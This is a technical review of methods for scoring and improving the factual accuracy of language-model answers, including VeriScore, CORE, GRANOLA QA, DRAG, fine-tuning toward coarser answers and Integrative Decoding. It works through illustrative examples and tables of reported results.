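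Making a claim vaguer can also lower a text's VeriScore, because the metric treats inconclusive claims as unsupported and the search may no longer find the right evidence. When annotators checked 320 claims against search results, they found 55% supported and fewer than 3% contradicted. Most of the rest were inconclusive, in some cases because the claim was too general to check. For example, one claim was that a systematic review on nicotine appeared in a certain journal in 2019, with no indication of which review.

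VeriScore sets K separately for each domain, as the median number of claims it extracts per response across all the tested models. This adapts the target to the kind of text, but it makes a response's score depend on which other models are in the comparison. For instance, a response with 15 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.60 if K is 30 and 0.75 if K is 20. If every other model became terser, this response's score would rise without the response changing. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that adding one model's new responses to the pool moved the median for biographies to 23 claims.

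Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, argue that model behavior alone cannot determine the right number of facts, which also depends on the question and the level of detail requested. Recall normally means the share of a known list that an answer contains, so it cannot exceed 1. F1@K has no such list and divides the number of supported claims by K, so a response with more than K supported claims would have a recall above 1 if the formula did not cap it. The cap hides this problem, but a response with a recall of 1 may still lack what the reader wanted.

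The definition of K also varies between papers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes it as the median number of supported claims, not extracted claims. The supported median can't be higher than the extracted one and will usually be lower, which makes full recall easier to reach.

VeriScore also counts some claims that do not help the reader. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found repeated and irrelevant claims among those VeriScore marked as supported. In one response, a model trained for factuality wrote that it was not familiar with the artist Kubota Beisen and instead offered general information about Japanese art, which can be true without answering the question.

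### CORE: filtering the claims before checking them

CORE leaves the checker unchanged and filters the list of claims that reaches it. Jiang and colleagues designed it to keep the most informative set of claims in which no claim repeats another. For claims numbered 1 to N, xᵢ is 1 if CORE keeps claim i and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is the claim's weight. The filter solves an integer program, an optimization problem in which the variables must be whole numbers:

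maximize Σ wᵢxᵢ

subject to Σ pᵢxᵢ ≤ 0, and xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 whenever claim i entails claim j or claim j entails claim i.

The condition on pairs removes repetition. Two paraphrases entail each other, so CORE can keep only one. A birth date entails a birth year, so CORE can keep the date or the year but not both.

The other condition guards against splitting mistakes, because the model that extracts the claims sometimes writes one that the original text did not make. The user chooses the minimum share p of claims that must be faithful, meaning entailed by the sentence they came from. Each claim gets pᵢ = p − 1 if it is faithful and pᵢ = p otherwise. If CORE keeps m claims and f of them are faithful, their pᵢ values sum to pm − f, which is at most zero exactly when f/m is at least p.

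The weights deal with obvious claims. A user, or a language model, first lists "bleached" claims that are very likely to be true of anything in the domain. For biographies, the list includes that the subject is a person, exists, breathes, has some abilities and is famous. The weight of a claim c is then

w(c) = −log P(c | bleached claims)

A claim that anyone could have predicted from the bleached list has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0, and a surprising claim has a high weight. In practice, a model trained to estimate how probable one sentence makes another estimates the probability of c from each bleached claim separately, and CORE uses the lowest weight. If an ordinary entailment classifier finds that any bleached claim entails c, CORE sets the weight to zero. Finally, CORE subtracts a small constant from every weight, so claims with no information end up slightly below zero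 and drop out.

Because its weights are logarithmic, CORE also selects the combined claim "X and Y" over the two separate claims if the combination is less probable than the product of their probabilities. In the team's example, a text says that a coin lands heads and tails. If this is split into two claims, exactly one is true, so precision is 50%. The combined claim is impossible, so it gets a very high weight. CORE therefore selects only that claim, and precision is zero.

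To illustrate the whole procedure, suppose a model writes a biography of an invented novelist. It gives her birthday as 22 March 1958, but she was born on 19 May 1958. The splitter extracts five claims, all faithful to the model's text. The probabilities in the table are made up, and the weights are calculated with natural logarithms, before CORE subtracts its constant.

| Claim | P given bleached claims | Weight | Kept | True |
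|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is a person | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| She was born in 1958 | 0.01 | 4.6 | No | Yes |
| She was born on 22 March 1958 | 0.000027 | 10.5 | Yes | No |
| She wrote novels | 0.001 | 6.9 | Yes | Yes |
| She was a novelist | 0.001 | 6.9 | No | Yes |

Four of the five claims are true, so ordinary precision is 80%. CORE drops the first claim as obvious, keeps the full date instead of the year because the full date has a higher weight, and keeps one of the two paraphrases about novels, chosen arbitrarily because their weights are tied. One of the two remaining claims is true, so precision is 50%. The correct year no longer counts as a separate true claim that offsets the wrong day.

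If the model writes only "1958", however, CORE keeps the year and one claim about novels. Both are true, so precision rises to 100%. The weights help determine which claims CORE checks, but the final average counts each remaining claim equally. A less specific date therefore does not lower the score, as long as the year is not obvious from the bleached list.

Jiang and colleagues compared scores with and without the filter on several domains. The table shows the factual precision of Mistral's texts, in percent, with the score before filtering to the left of each arrow.

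| Domain and checker | Ordinary text | Obvious claims | Repeated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 |
| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 |

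Both tricks score higher than ordinary text in every row before filtering and lower in every row after it. Filtering generally changes ordinary text's scores little, except in medicine, where they drop by 12 points. In the experiment with deliberately damaged biographies, adding obvious or repetitive sentences no longer raised the damaged versions' scores above those of the originals. The choice of entailment model seems to matter little, since scores from three models had correlations of 0.98 or more.

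The filter is less complete than the ranking suggests. More than half of the claims it kept from the obvious geography texts were supported, so some easy facts probably got past the bleached list. An attacker could also look for easy facts that are not on the list. Because CORE adjusts precision, it also needs a separate penalty for short answers. If it reduces twenty paraphrases of a true fact to one claim, precision is 1 out of 1. In the tests, the repeated texts scored much lower, perhaps because CORE keeps the least predictable wording, which is also the most likely to contain an error.

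### Recall against a list of important facts

A list of the facts an answer should contain would replace the arbitrary target K. *VeriFact* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,096 prompts with such lists, and Jafari and colleagues added a measure of each fact's importance. Their system retrieves documents for a question from Wikipedia, Google or the dataset's own references and uses a language model to extract atomic facts from them. It then groups near-duplicate facts and keeps one from each group.

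A language model then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how directly it answers the question, and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 puts both ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, as r and s. The fact's importance is αr + βs, where α and β set the balance between the two, and the researchers set both to 1 for their main score. They rank the facts and can keep either a fixed number or all those above a threshold. A judge decides which of the remaining facts the answer states or clearly implies, and

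weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts / total importance of all the facts on the list.

Suppose the list for the novelist has three facts: her most famous book (ratings of 5 and 5, importance of 2), her birth date (ratings of 4 and 3, importance of 1.25), and the street where she once lived (ratings of 2 and 1, importance of 0.25). An answer that names only the book has an unweighted recall of 1/3 but a weighted recall of 2/3.5, or 0.57. Adding that she existed would change neither figure, because that fact isn't on the list.

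This metric can also penalize coarsening, which F1@K and CORE do not. The extraction prompt asks for specific facts, and the judge must not accept a claim that is merely compatible with a fact, so "Born in 1958" doesn't cover a full birth date. But the penalty depends on the extracted facts, so the year is enough if the documents give only the year.

The researchers tested six models on 183 biographies and on 200 prompts each from two other datasets, LongFact and LongForm. With all facts weighted equally, every model had higher precision than recall on biographies and LongForm. GPT-4o mini, for example, had 33.4% precision and 7.2% recall on LongForm. On LongFact, however, three of the six models had higher recall than precision, so the paper's conclusion that models are much better at precision than at recall doesn't hold there.

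Precision on biographies was between 6% and 14%, far below the figures that FActScore gave older models. These low scores may understate accuracy, because most of the failed claims lacked support in the retrieved documents but did not contradict them. Recall also depends on retrieval, since a fact that the retrieval step misses is left off the list used to measure it.

Writing more claims did not reliably improve the results. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for each fact on the list and had the highest recall, 44.4%, but the lowest precision, 28.6%. GPT-4o mini made 5.2 claims per fact and had nearly the same recall, 42.6%, with the highest precision of the six models, 38.6%. Jafari and colleagues also ranked facts by importance and found that models covered the few most important ones better than the full set. An answer with low unweighted recall can therefore still be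 adequate for a reader who wants the essentials.

### What still gets through

Another invented case shows how differently the corrections score a coarse answer. Suppose a reader wants ten detailed facts about the novelist, and K is 10. The reference list contains those ten detailed facts, all equally important. In the table, CORE means factual precision after filtering, without its optional relevance check.

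| Response | Precision | F1@10 | CORE | Recall from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten detailed claims, five of them true | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Coarse versions of all ten, all true | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Ten obvious claims, all true | 1.00 | 1.00 | No claims left | 0 |
| Ten true claims about another subject | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| One detailed claim, true | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

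F1@K catches only the short answer. CORE catches the obvious one, and its relevance check could also remove claims about another subject. Combining CORE with a target number of claims would catch all three, but the coarse answer would still get a full score. VeriScore would score the responses much as F1@K does, except for claims it classifies as unverifiable.

Recall against a list of facts gives the coarse answer a score of zero, the same as ten obvious claims, though a reader learns something from the novelist's birth year and nationality. Recall also ignores errors, so a response with all ten facts and ninety false claims would score perfectly. Jafari and colleagues therefore report recall together with precision. Partial credit would be fairer to coarse answers, and *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives some credit for naming the right genus but not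 the species. The size of that credit determines how sure a model should be of the species before naming it.

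## Short answers made coarser until the samples agree

A model that is unsure of a one-fact answer can guess, decline to answer, or give a coarser version of the fact. The best choice depends on how much credit a coarser answer earns, which researchers have set in several ways.

### Credit for each level of detail

Most tests of question answering compare a model's answer with references at a single level of detail. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, proposed an alternative called GRANOLA QA, in which each question has a list of correct answers ordered from fine to coarse. For the question of where Fiona Lewis was born, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. An answer counts as accurate if it matches any item on the list. Its informativeness depends on which item it matches:

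informativeness = exp(−λ(i − 1))

Here i is the position of the finest matching item. A match with the first item gets a credit of 1, and the credit shrinks by the same factor with each step down the list. Wrong answers and declining to answer both get 0. The evaluator chooses λ, and a larger λ gives coarse answers less credit.

Suppose the list in the example of the ten sampled birth dates contains the day, the year and the decade. If we treat the share of samples that imply an answer as the probability that the answer is correct, the expected informativeness is that share multiplied by the credit.

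| Answer | Share of samples | Expected informativeness, λ = 0.5 | Expected informativeness, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 1958 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1958 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| The 1950s | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

The decade is the best answer when λ is below about 0.11, the year when λ is 0.5, and the full date when λ is 1. The result also depends on how many levels the list has. If the list included the month, the year would move from second place to third, and its expected informativeness at λ = 0.5 would fall to 0.33. The full date would then be the best answer at that λ, even though neither the answers nor the model's knowledge had changed.

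This matters because the lists vary in length. Yona and colleagues built GRANOLA-EQ, a dataset of 12,452 questions, by having a language model write coarser versions of existing reference answers and decide how many levels to include. Ellinger and colleagues point out that "England" appears at every level, from the finest to the coarsest. The answers seem reliable. Yona and colleagues manually checked 124 questions and found no factual errors, though some answers were uninformative or in the wrong order.

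### Returning what the samples share

The same paper introduced DRAG ("decoding with response aggregation"). The model answers a question several times, and a language model then returns the most specific answer consistent with all of the samples. If the sampled birthplaces are Hamburg twice, Bonn once and Berlin once, it should return Germany. If the samples have nothing meaningful in common, it returns "IDK" ("I don't know"). Drawing more samples or raising the temperature makes the samples more varied and the final answer coarser.

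When samples disagree about details, DRAG returns a coarser answer that they agree on. Applied strictly to the ten birth dates, it would return "the 1950s", because one sample gives 1957 and a single outlier is enough to make it drop the year. A majority vote would return "22 March 1958", even though only four of the ten samples support that date.

Yona and colleagues report that DRAG raises accuracy by nearly 20 points. This is the difference between marking DRAG's answers against only the most specific reference answer and marking the same answers against the whole list. It is not an improvement over ordinary decoding, for which the same change in marking adds only about five points.

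DRAG also compares favorably with ordinary decoding, though by a smaller margin. With ordinary decoding, PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, answered 50% of questions wrongly and gave coarse correct answers to about 5%. With DRAG, errors fell to between 35% and 37%, coarse correct answers rose to about 20%, and the model declined about 7% of questions. By subtraction, detailed correct answers fell from about 45% to 37%, so DRAG removed some correct details along with many wrong ones. On these rounded figures, DRAG is worthwhile if a coarse correct answer is worth more than about half as much as a detailed one.

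DRAG's accuracy also held up better for obscure subjects when coarse answers counted as correct. Yona and colleagues conclude that models have learned coarse facts about rare people and places even where they lack the details. But they acknowledge that coarse answers are also easier to guess. A model can answer "Russia" for the birthplace of someone with a Russian-sounding name without having learned anything about that person.

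### Teaching a model to choose the level

DRAG has to sample many answers each time someone asks a question. Ellinger and Groh instead used samples to build training data, so that the trained model could give a suitably coarse answer in one attempt. They fine-tuned (trained further) four existing models: LFM2.5 with 1.2 billion parameters, Ministral 3 with 3 billion, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion and Gemma 4 with 31 billion. Most of the training questions asked when or where a prominent person was born or died, and the team prepared them in four steps:

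1. The model answers each question 20 times.
2. Software works out the coarser values that each answer implies. A date implies a month, year, decade and century, and a city implies a region, country and continent.
3. The training target is the finest value that at least 16 of the 20 answers support. If the answers are usable but no value reaches 16, the target is "I don't know".
4. The researchers rewrite the model's own answers to state the target value, and train the model on the results.

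For the novelist in the birth-date example, the target would be "1958", since nine of the ten samples support it. The procedure does not check whether the target is true. When asked when the film director David Lean died, Gemma originally gave the wrong day in April 1991. All 20 samples agreed on the month, though, and the fine-tuned model correctly answered "April 1991". All 20 samples also gave 1898 as the chemist Harold Urey's birth year. The fine-tuned model repeated that year, but Urey was born in 1893.

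A control experiment on LFM suggests that the training works because the samples agree. When Ellinger and Groh trained the model on rewritten versions of its single default answers, it did slightly worse than before. Training it on the shared values, with the same questions and the same number of examples, improved it substantially.

### A utility based on information

To judge whether the new answers are better, Ellinger and Groh score each one by how far it narrows the possibilities. Suppose a reader initially knows only that a date falls somewhere in a period of 1,000 years. If an answer leaves a period of w years, its normalized information gain is

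G = log(1,000 / w) / log(1,000 / (1/365))

The denominator is the gain from learning the exact day, so G is 1 for a day, 0.539 for a year, 0.360 for a decade and 0.180 for a century. A correct answer scores its G, a wrong answer scores −1 at any level of detail, and declining to answer scores 0. For places, the researchers calculate G from the number of cities that remain possible, which gives 0.505 for a country and 0.181 for a continent.

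If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected utility is pG − (1 − p). Answering is better than giving no answer when p is greater than 1/(1 + G). The table shows this calculation for the ten birth dates, again treating shares of samples as probabilities.

| Answer | Gain if correct | Share of samples | Expected utility | Probability needed to beat no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
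| 22 March 1958 | 1.000 | 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1958 | 0.539 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| The 1950s | 0.360 | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| The twentieth century | 0.180 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

The year scores slightly higher than the decade, and the full date scores lower than giving no answer. Unlike the credits in GRANOLA QA, these scores do not change when the month is added to the list of possible answers. They do depend on the starting period, so a reader who already knows that the novelist lived in the twentieth century learns nothing from the last answer in the table.

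The last column also shows that a coarse answer needs a higher probability of being right than a fine one, because a correct coarse answer adds less utility and a wrong one subtracts just as much. The training rule, however, requires 80% agreement at every level. If exactly 16 of 20 samples agree on a century, the rule makes that century the target, but its expected utility is −0.06. If 15 samples agree on the day and 19 on the year, the rule makes the year the target, although the day has the higher expected utility (0.50 against 0.46).

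An older method for labelling images uses nearly the same formula. In *Hedging Your Bets*, Deng, Krause and colleagues noted that a system could be right about every picture by labelling it "entity", so they looked for the labels that give the most information while keeping accuracy above a chosen minimum. Their solution adds a constant c to each label's information gain, multiplies the sum by the label's probability of being correct, and picks the label with the highest result. Raising c makes the system choose coarser labels, so they adjust c until accuracy reaches the minimum.

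An error penalty has the same effect. If a wrong answer reduces utility by c, the expected utility is p(G + c) − c, and the best answer is again the one with the highest p(G + c). Ellinger and Groh's penalty corresponds to c = 1 on their normalized scale, but they chose it directly instead of deriving it from a target accuracy.

### Fixed levels compared with learned ones

A much simpler method is to coarsen every answer to the same level. Ellinger and Groh included this as a baseline, which they call the best fixed cap. For each model, they tried every level on the test questions and kept the one with the highest utility, an advantage a developer would not have in practice. The table shows the results for dates, with utility multiplied by 100. The shares of wrong and missing answers are calculated from the published scores with and without the error penalty.

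| Model and method | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM, original | 13.84 | 86 | 1 | −73.52 |
| LFM, century cap | 87.11 | 12 | 1 | 3.40 |
| LFM, fine-tuned | 55.97 | 14 | 30 | 3.49 |
| Ministral, original | 38.36 | 61 | 0 | −23.83 |
| Ministral, year cap | 74.53 | 25 | 0 | 15.04 |
| Ministral, fine-tuned | 69.50 | 10 | 20 | 29.59 |
| Qwen, original | 61.01 | 39 | 0 | 19.98 |
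| Qwen, year cap | 83.96 | 16 | 0 | 29.25 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 70.13 | 19 | 10 | 37.50 |
| Gemma, original | 50.00 | 48 | 2 | −2.63 |
| Gemma, year cap | 83.33 | 15 | 2 | 29.85 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 62.58 | 36 | 2 | 15.52 |

The fixed cap has the highest accuracy for every model, but accuracy is a poor measure of how useful the answers are. Cutting LFM's answers to the century makes 87.11% of them correct, yet the utility is only 3.40. A correct century adds 18 points and a wrong one subtracts 100, so the 12% of answers that are wrong cancel most of the points from the correct ones.

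Cutting Ministral's dates to the year raises its accuracy from 38.36% to 74.53%, so about three in five of its wrong dates must have contained the right year. Fine-tuning gives lower accuracy than this cap, 69.50%, but nearly twice the utility. The fine-tuned model still gives the full date for some people, and its wrong answers fall from 61% to 10%, partly because it declines a fifth of the questions.

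On dates, fine-tuning clearly beats the fixed cap only for Ministral. For Qwen, the 95% confidence interval for fine-tuning's advantage just includes zero, and for LFM the advantage is 0.10 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. Even so, the capped LFM almost always names a century, while the fine-tuned one declines 30% of the questions. The comparison does not show how much of fine-tuning's benefit comes from choosing the right level of specificity and how much from declining to answer, because a cap cannot turn an answer into "I don't know".

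Gemma does 14 points worse than its fixed cap. Its samples often agreed on precise dates, so more than half of its date targets were exact days, and the fine-tuned model still gets 36% of the dates wrong. This fits what Tan and colleagues found, that self-consistent errors do not become rarer as models grow. A stricter rule might have helped, since on a separate set of questions Gemma's date targets had an average utility of 35.66 when all 20 samples had to agree, compared with 26.37 at the 80% threshold. Ellinger and Groh used one threshold for all four models and did not retrain Gemma with a stricter one.

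The ranking also depends on the penalty for errors. If wrong answers earned 0 instead of −1, fine-tuned Gemma would score about 51 and its year cap about 45. The cap scores higher than fine-tuning once the penalty exceeds about 0.31 per error. For Ministral, both methods would score about 40 without the penalty. Qwen's original answers would score slightly higher than its fine-tuned ones, 58.98 against 57.00, so fine-tuning improves Qwen's penalized score only by reducing errors.

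DRAG gave mixed results in the same tests. On dates, it nearly matched fine-tuning for Qwen and beat it for Gemma, but it reduced Ministral's utility to −32.64. LFM sometimes repeated parts of the DRAG instructions instead of combining the answers it had received.

### When training produces too little information

The clearest loss of information occurred on questions about places. Fine-tuning raised Ministral's utility from −11.97 to 4.83, but its accuracy fell from 44.09% to 31.89%. The published scores imply that the fine-tuned model gave wrong answers to only about 6% of these questions and no answer to about 62%. Without the error penalty, its score would have dropped from 43.93 to 11.13, so it conveyed about a quarter as much correct information as before. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether naming the wrong city does as much harm as naming the right one does good. The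 figures for places are less reliable than those for dates because the software that interprets place names made mistakes. In one audit, it processed 21 of 25 answers correctly.

In a preliminary experiment on LFM, leaving out the "I don't know" examples raised accuracy on dates from 64.04% to 79.18% but lowered utility from 8.31 to 1.41. Utility fell because the extra errors reduced it more than the extra correct answers increased it.

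Ellinger and Groh also tested the models on kinds of questions absent from the training data, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. The fine-tuned models were more likely to give a coarser answer where the original model had been less confident, so they had learned something about when to be less specific. The odds of a coarser answer were 1.3 to 11.3 times as high for the least confident quarter of answers as for the most confident quarter, depending on the model and dataset.

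The researchers ranked a correct answer above no answer, no answer above a wrong one, and the more specific of two correct answers above the other. By this ranking, the fine-tuned answers won more often than the original ones for the three smaller models. Gemma's original answers won 1,103 comparisons, and in 916 of them, the fine-tuned model had replaced a refusal with an error. The original Gemma declined about half of the questions, while the fine-tuned version declined fewer than 3%. Only 105 of Gemma's 4,414 training targets were "I don't know", which may have taught it to answer almost everything.

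The researchers then compared each model with generic sentences, such as that a book "was written by an author" or that a person "was married to someone". These sentences won more comparisons than they lost against all four models, before and after fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned model | Model's answer wins (%) | Generic sentence wins (%) | Tie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | 32.96 | 61.90 | 5.10 |
| Ministral | 34.36 | 63.93 | 1.71 |
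| Qwen | 32.79 | 48.07 | 19.15 |
| Gemma | 31.84 | 63.89 | 4.05 |

The generic sentences win because the researchers count them as correct by definition, so they beat every wrong answer and refusal. A model wins only when its answer is both correct and more specific, and the fine-tuned models were correct on 36% to 53% of these questions. The rule also gives a generic sentence full credit for each win, however little information it contains. A score based on information gain would rate "an author" about the same as no answer, because the question already implies that the book has one.

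Fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy from 20.26% to 52.77%, but the share of answers that were both correct and more specific than the generic sentence rose only from 20.26% to 32.79%. About 20 of the 32.5 points gained therefore came from answers that were no more informative than the generic sentence. For LFM, however, most of the gain came from more specific answers.

### Training toward finer answers

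Some models may have the opposite problem and give coarse answers when they could give finer correct ones. Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025), in *InFact*, give the example of a model that gives Barack Obama's birthplace as the United States, although it can give Honolulu. They trained models in two stages to give the finest correct answer available.

In the first stage, called structure tuning, the model answers questions that each have correct answers at several levels of specificity. If the model's answer is correct but coarse, the training target is an answer one level finer. If the answer is correct and already at the finest level, the researchers skip the question. If the answer is wrong, the target is "I don't know". In the second stage, a correct answer at level j earns a reward of 1/√j, where level 1 is the finest. Declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. The researchers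 use these rewards to rank answers for DPO.

The reward favors detail less strongly than its aim might suggest. For the ten birth dates, the expected rewards for giving the day, year and decade are −0.20, 0.54 and 0.58. The decade has the highest expected reward because 1/√j falls slowly, so the decade still earns 0.58 of the credit for the full date. Ellinger and Groh's utility, which was designed to let models be coarse when they are unsure, would be highest for the year.

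On GRANOLA questions, training Llama 3.1 8B this way raised accuracy from 61.1% to 74.8% and informativeness from 53.4 to 64.2. Fine-tuning on the finest answers alone gave 71.5% and 58.0. The correct answers may not have become more detailed. Informativeness divided by accuracy was 0.87 before training and 0.86 after, so if both measures count every question, the gain in informativeness came from more answers being correct. If accuracy excludes questions the model declined, as Yona and colleagues define it, the correct answers may also have become more detailed.

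Cohen and colleagues conclude that accuracy and informativeness can improve together. But on other question sets, some of the improvement in accuracy came from answering fewer questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 28.9% to 61.7%, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 28.9% to 21.5%, so the trained model attempted only about 35% of them. On trivia questions, the share of all questions answered correctly fell less, from 53.5% to 47.2%.

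Rewarding detail may also have encouraged longer answers. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of the trained models' mistakes and found that 13% were answers much longer than the original model's. They suspect that the models had learned to associate length with informativeness. Finer reference answers carry another risk, because they may include facts the model hasn't learned. Ellinger and Groh cite evidence that training on such facts can increase false claims, which is one reason they built their targets from information the model had already produced.

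### Measuring detail without a list of levels

Many answers lack the natural levels of specificity that dates and places have. Jiang and colleagues, in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, coarsen answers without a fixed list of levels. They sample 100 answers to a question, start from the most common one, and add the answers closest to it in meaning until the set covers a chosen number of samples. A language model then writes a claim that fits everything in the set. Accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer on both sets of short questions they tested. They deliberately used a measure of correctness that does not penalize vagueness, so the result shows that the method controls accuracy but does not show that the answers remain useful.

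A model they trained on these rewrites can coarsen a claim until it tells the reader almost nothing. Starting from the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on 8 May 1994, it produced the year 1994 when the required confidence was moderate. When the required confidence was higher, it wrote that he was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate", which is longer than "1994". *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) applies coarsening to longer texts, where a system can treat each uncertain claim separately.

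Ellinger and colleagues designed Granuscore to measure detail in any wording, which is needed to catch answers like this automatically. It represents words as points in a space, with general terms near the center and specific terms farther out. A model trained on GRANOLA-EQ uses a phrase's distances from the center and from 999 fixed reference points to give it a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores for more specific phrases. A sentence's score is the average over its phrases. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29.32, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 81.60.

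Granuscore put 89.03% of pairs in the right order when both answers came from the same GRANOLA-EQ list, and 83.76% when they came from any two lists. Counting words did barely better than chance. But when Ellinger and Groh compared both measures with human judgments of complete answers from their models, word count matched the human labels on 64.20% of pairs and Granuscore on 58.02%. A combination of the two matched on 69.75%. Word count possibly did better because extra words often add details without making any single term more specific, and the annotators may have counted those details.

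Granuscore measures only how fine an answer is, so it cannot replace a check for correctness. Across six models and four question sets, wrong answers were finer on average than correct ones (66.0 against 69.6, where lower is finer). Part of this difference may reflect harder questions, since the reference answers were also much finer for the questions the models got wrong (45.8 against 59.4).

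## Choosing or combining long answers by agreement

When samples disagree about a single fact, DRAG returns a coarser answer. Samples of a long answer also differ in which facts they mention. If one biography of the novelist describes her first job and another describes her prizes, a method that keeps only what the samples share would delete both facts, even if both are correct and no sample contradicts either.

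Developers use agreement among long samples in three main ways, none of which changes the model. They return the whole sample that agrees best with the others, write a new answer from the claims that recur, or generate a new answer token by token by combining predictions that are each conditioned on a different sample.

### What each rule keeps

In an invented example, a model can give 40 true facts about the novelist. Ten appear in every sample, and each of the other 30 appears in half of the samples. The model also makes 20 false claims, each appearing in a tenth of the samples. If the claims appear independently, four samples give these averages.

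| Rule | True facts | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Return one sample at random | 25.0 | 2.0 |
| Keep claims found in all four samples | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Keep claims found in at least two samples | 30.6 | 1.0 |
| Keep every claim | 38.1 | 6.9 |

Combining samples can increase or reduce the amount of information, depending on how many samples must agree. Requiring all four to agree removes more than half of the true facts that a single sample would contain, while requiring only two adds true facts and halves the number of false ones.

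Returning a whole sample keeps about 25 true facts, unless the score used to choose it favors short samples. A sample with only the ten common facts has an average agreement of 1.0, because every other sample contains them. A sample with those ten and 15 more true facts averages 0.7. If the score sums agreement over the claims instead of averaging it, the shorter sample scores 10 and the longer one 17.5.

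### How Integrative Decoding works

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, compared all three approaches on long answers. Their own method starts from an objective with two parts:

H(y) = F(y) + λG(y)

F is the probability that a sample supports a claim in answer y, averaged over claims and samples. G measures whether y is a coherent response to the prompt, and λ sets the weight of G. Like other averages over claims, F can be highest for a very short answer.

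The software generates an answer without calculating F. It builds one input for each sample, consisting of the prompt, the sample, and a second copy of the prompt with an instruction to answer again. The model predicts the next token for each input, and the software chooses the token with the highest sum of log probabilities across the inputs. It then appends this token to every input and repeats. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a token with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 under two inputs (product 0.25) beats one with 0.9 and 0.1 (product 0.09). Cheng and colleagues assume that an answer's probability under these inputs reflects both its agreement with the samples and its coherence.

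They compared the method with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and uses no samples, and with several methods based on agreement:

- Universal self-consistency (USC), which Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, puts all the samples in one prompt and asks the model to pick the most consistent.
- Self-endorsement, from Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning*, splits the samples into claims and asks the model whether each of the other samples supports them. One version, SE-SL, returns the sample whose claims have the highest average support. The other, SE-RG, gives the model well-supported claims from all the samples and has it write a new answer.
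- Fine-grained self-consistency (FSC), from Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross*, asks the model to extract the main consensus of the samples and write a new answer from it.
- Self-reflection asks the model to extract the factual information from the samples and write a new answer.

The longest answers came from 120 LongFact prompts, which ask for detailed descriptions of an object and often produce more than a thousand tokens. Llama 3.1 70B split the answers into atomic claims, and GPT-4 judged whether each claim was true without seeing a reference text. The six models tested have 7 to 9 billion parameters and are all more than two years old. Integrative Decoding used 16 samples, self-endorsement used 10, and the other methods used 4 or 5.

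### True facts gained and lost on LongFact

Multiplying Recall@128 by 128 gives the approximate number of true facts per answer. This slightly undercounts the facts in the longest answers, apparently because recall is capped. The table shows the results for Llama 3, with the number of false claims estimated from precision and the number of true facts.

| Method | Precision (%) | Recall@128 (%) | True facts | False claims |
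|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 90.0 | 70.7 | 90 | 10 |
| USC | 89.7 | 71.8 | 92 | 11 |
| SE-SL | 92.5 | 68.0 | 87 | 7 |
| FSC | 92.5 | 47.3 | 61 | 5 |
| SE-RG | 91.8 | 47.7 | 61 | 5 |
| Self-reflection | 89.4 | 46.1 | 59 | 7 |
| Integrative Decoding | 92.2 | 77.7 | 99 | 8 |

FSC has the same precision as SE-SL but about 26 fewer true facts. Its precision is 2.5 points higher than that of greedy decoding, but it loses about 30 true facts while avoiding only about 5 false ones. Deleting 35 of the greedy answer's claims at random would have removed 3 or 4 false ones, so FSC was only slightly better than chance at removing errors.

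The next table shows the change in true facts per answer, relative to greedy decoding, for all six models.

| Method | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2 | Gemma 2 | GLM-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USC | −4 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +4 |
| SE-SL | −1 | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| FSC | −15 | −30 | −4 | −24 | −10 | −31 |
| SE-RG | −27 | −29 | −22 | −16 | −20 | −18 |
| Self-reflection | −22 | −31 | +2 | −14 | −21 | −33 |
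| Integrative Decoding | +2 | +9 | +9 | +9 | +15 | +5 |

FSC and SE-RG lost true facts on every model, though FSC lost few on Mistral. Their precision didn't always improve. On Llama 2, for example, SE-RG lost 27 true facts and its precision fell by 2.9 points. Integrative Decoding improved both precision and recall on all six models.

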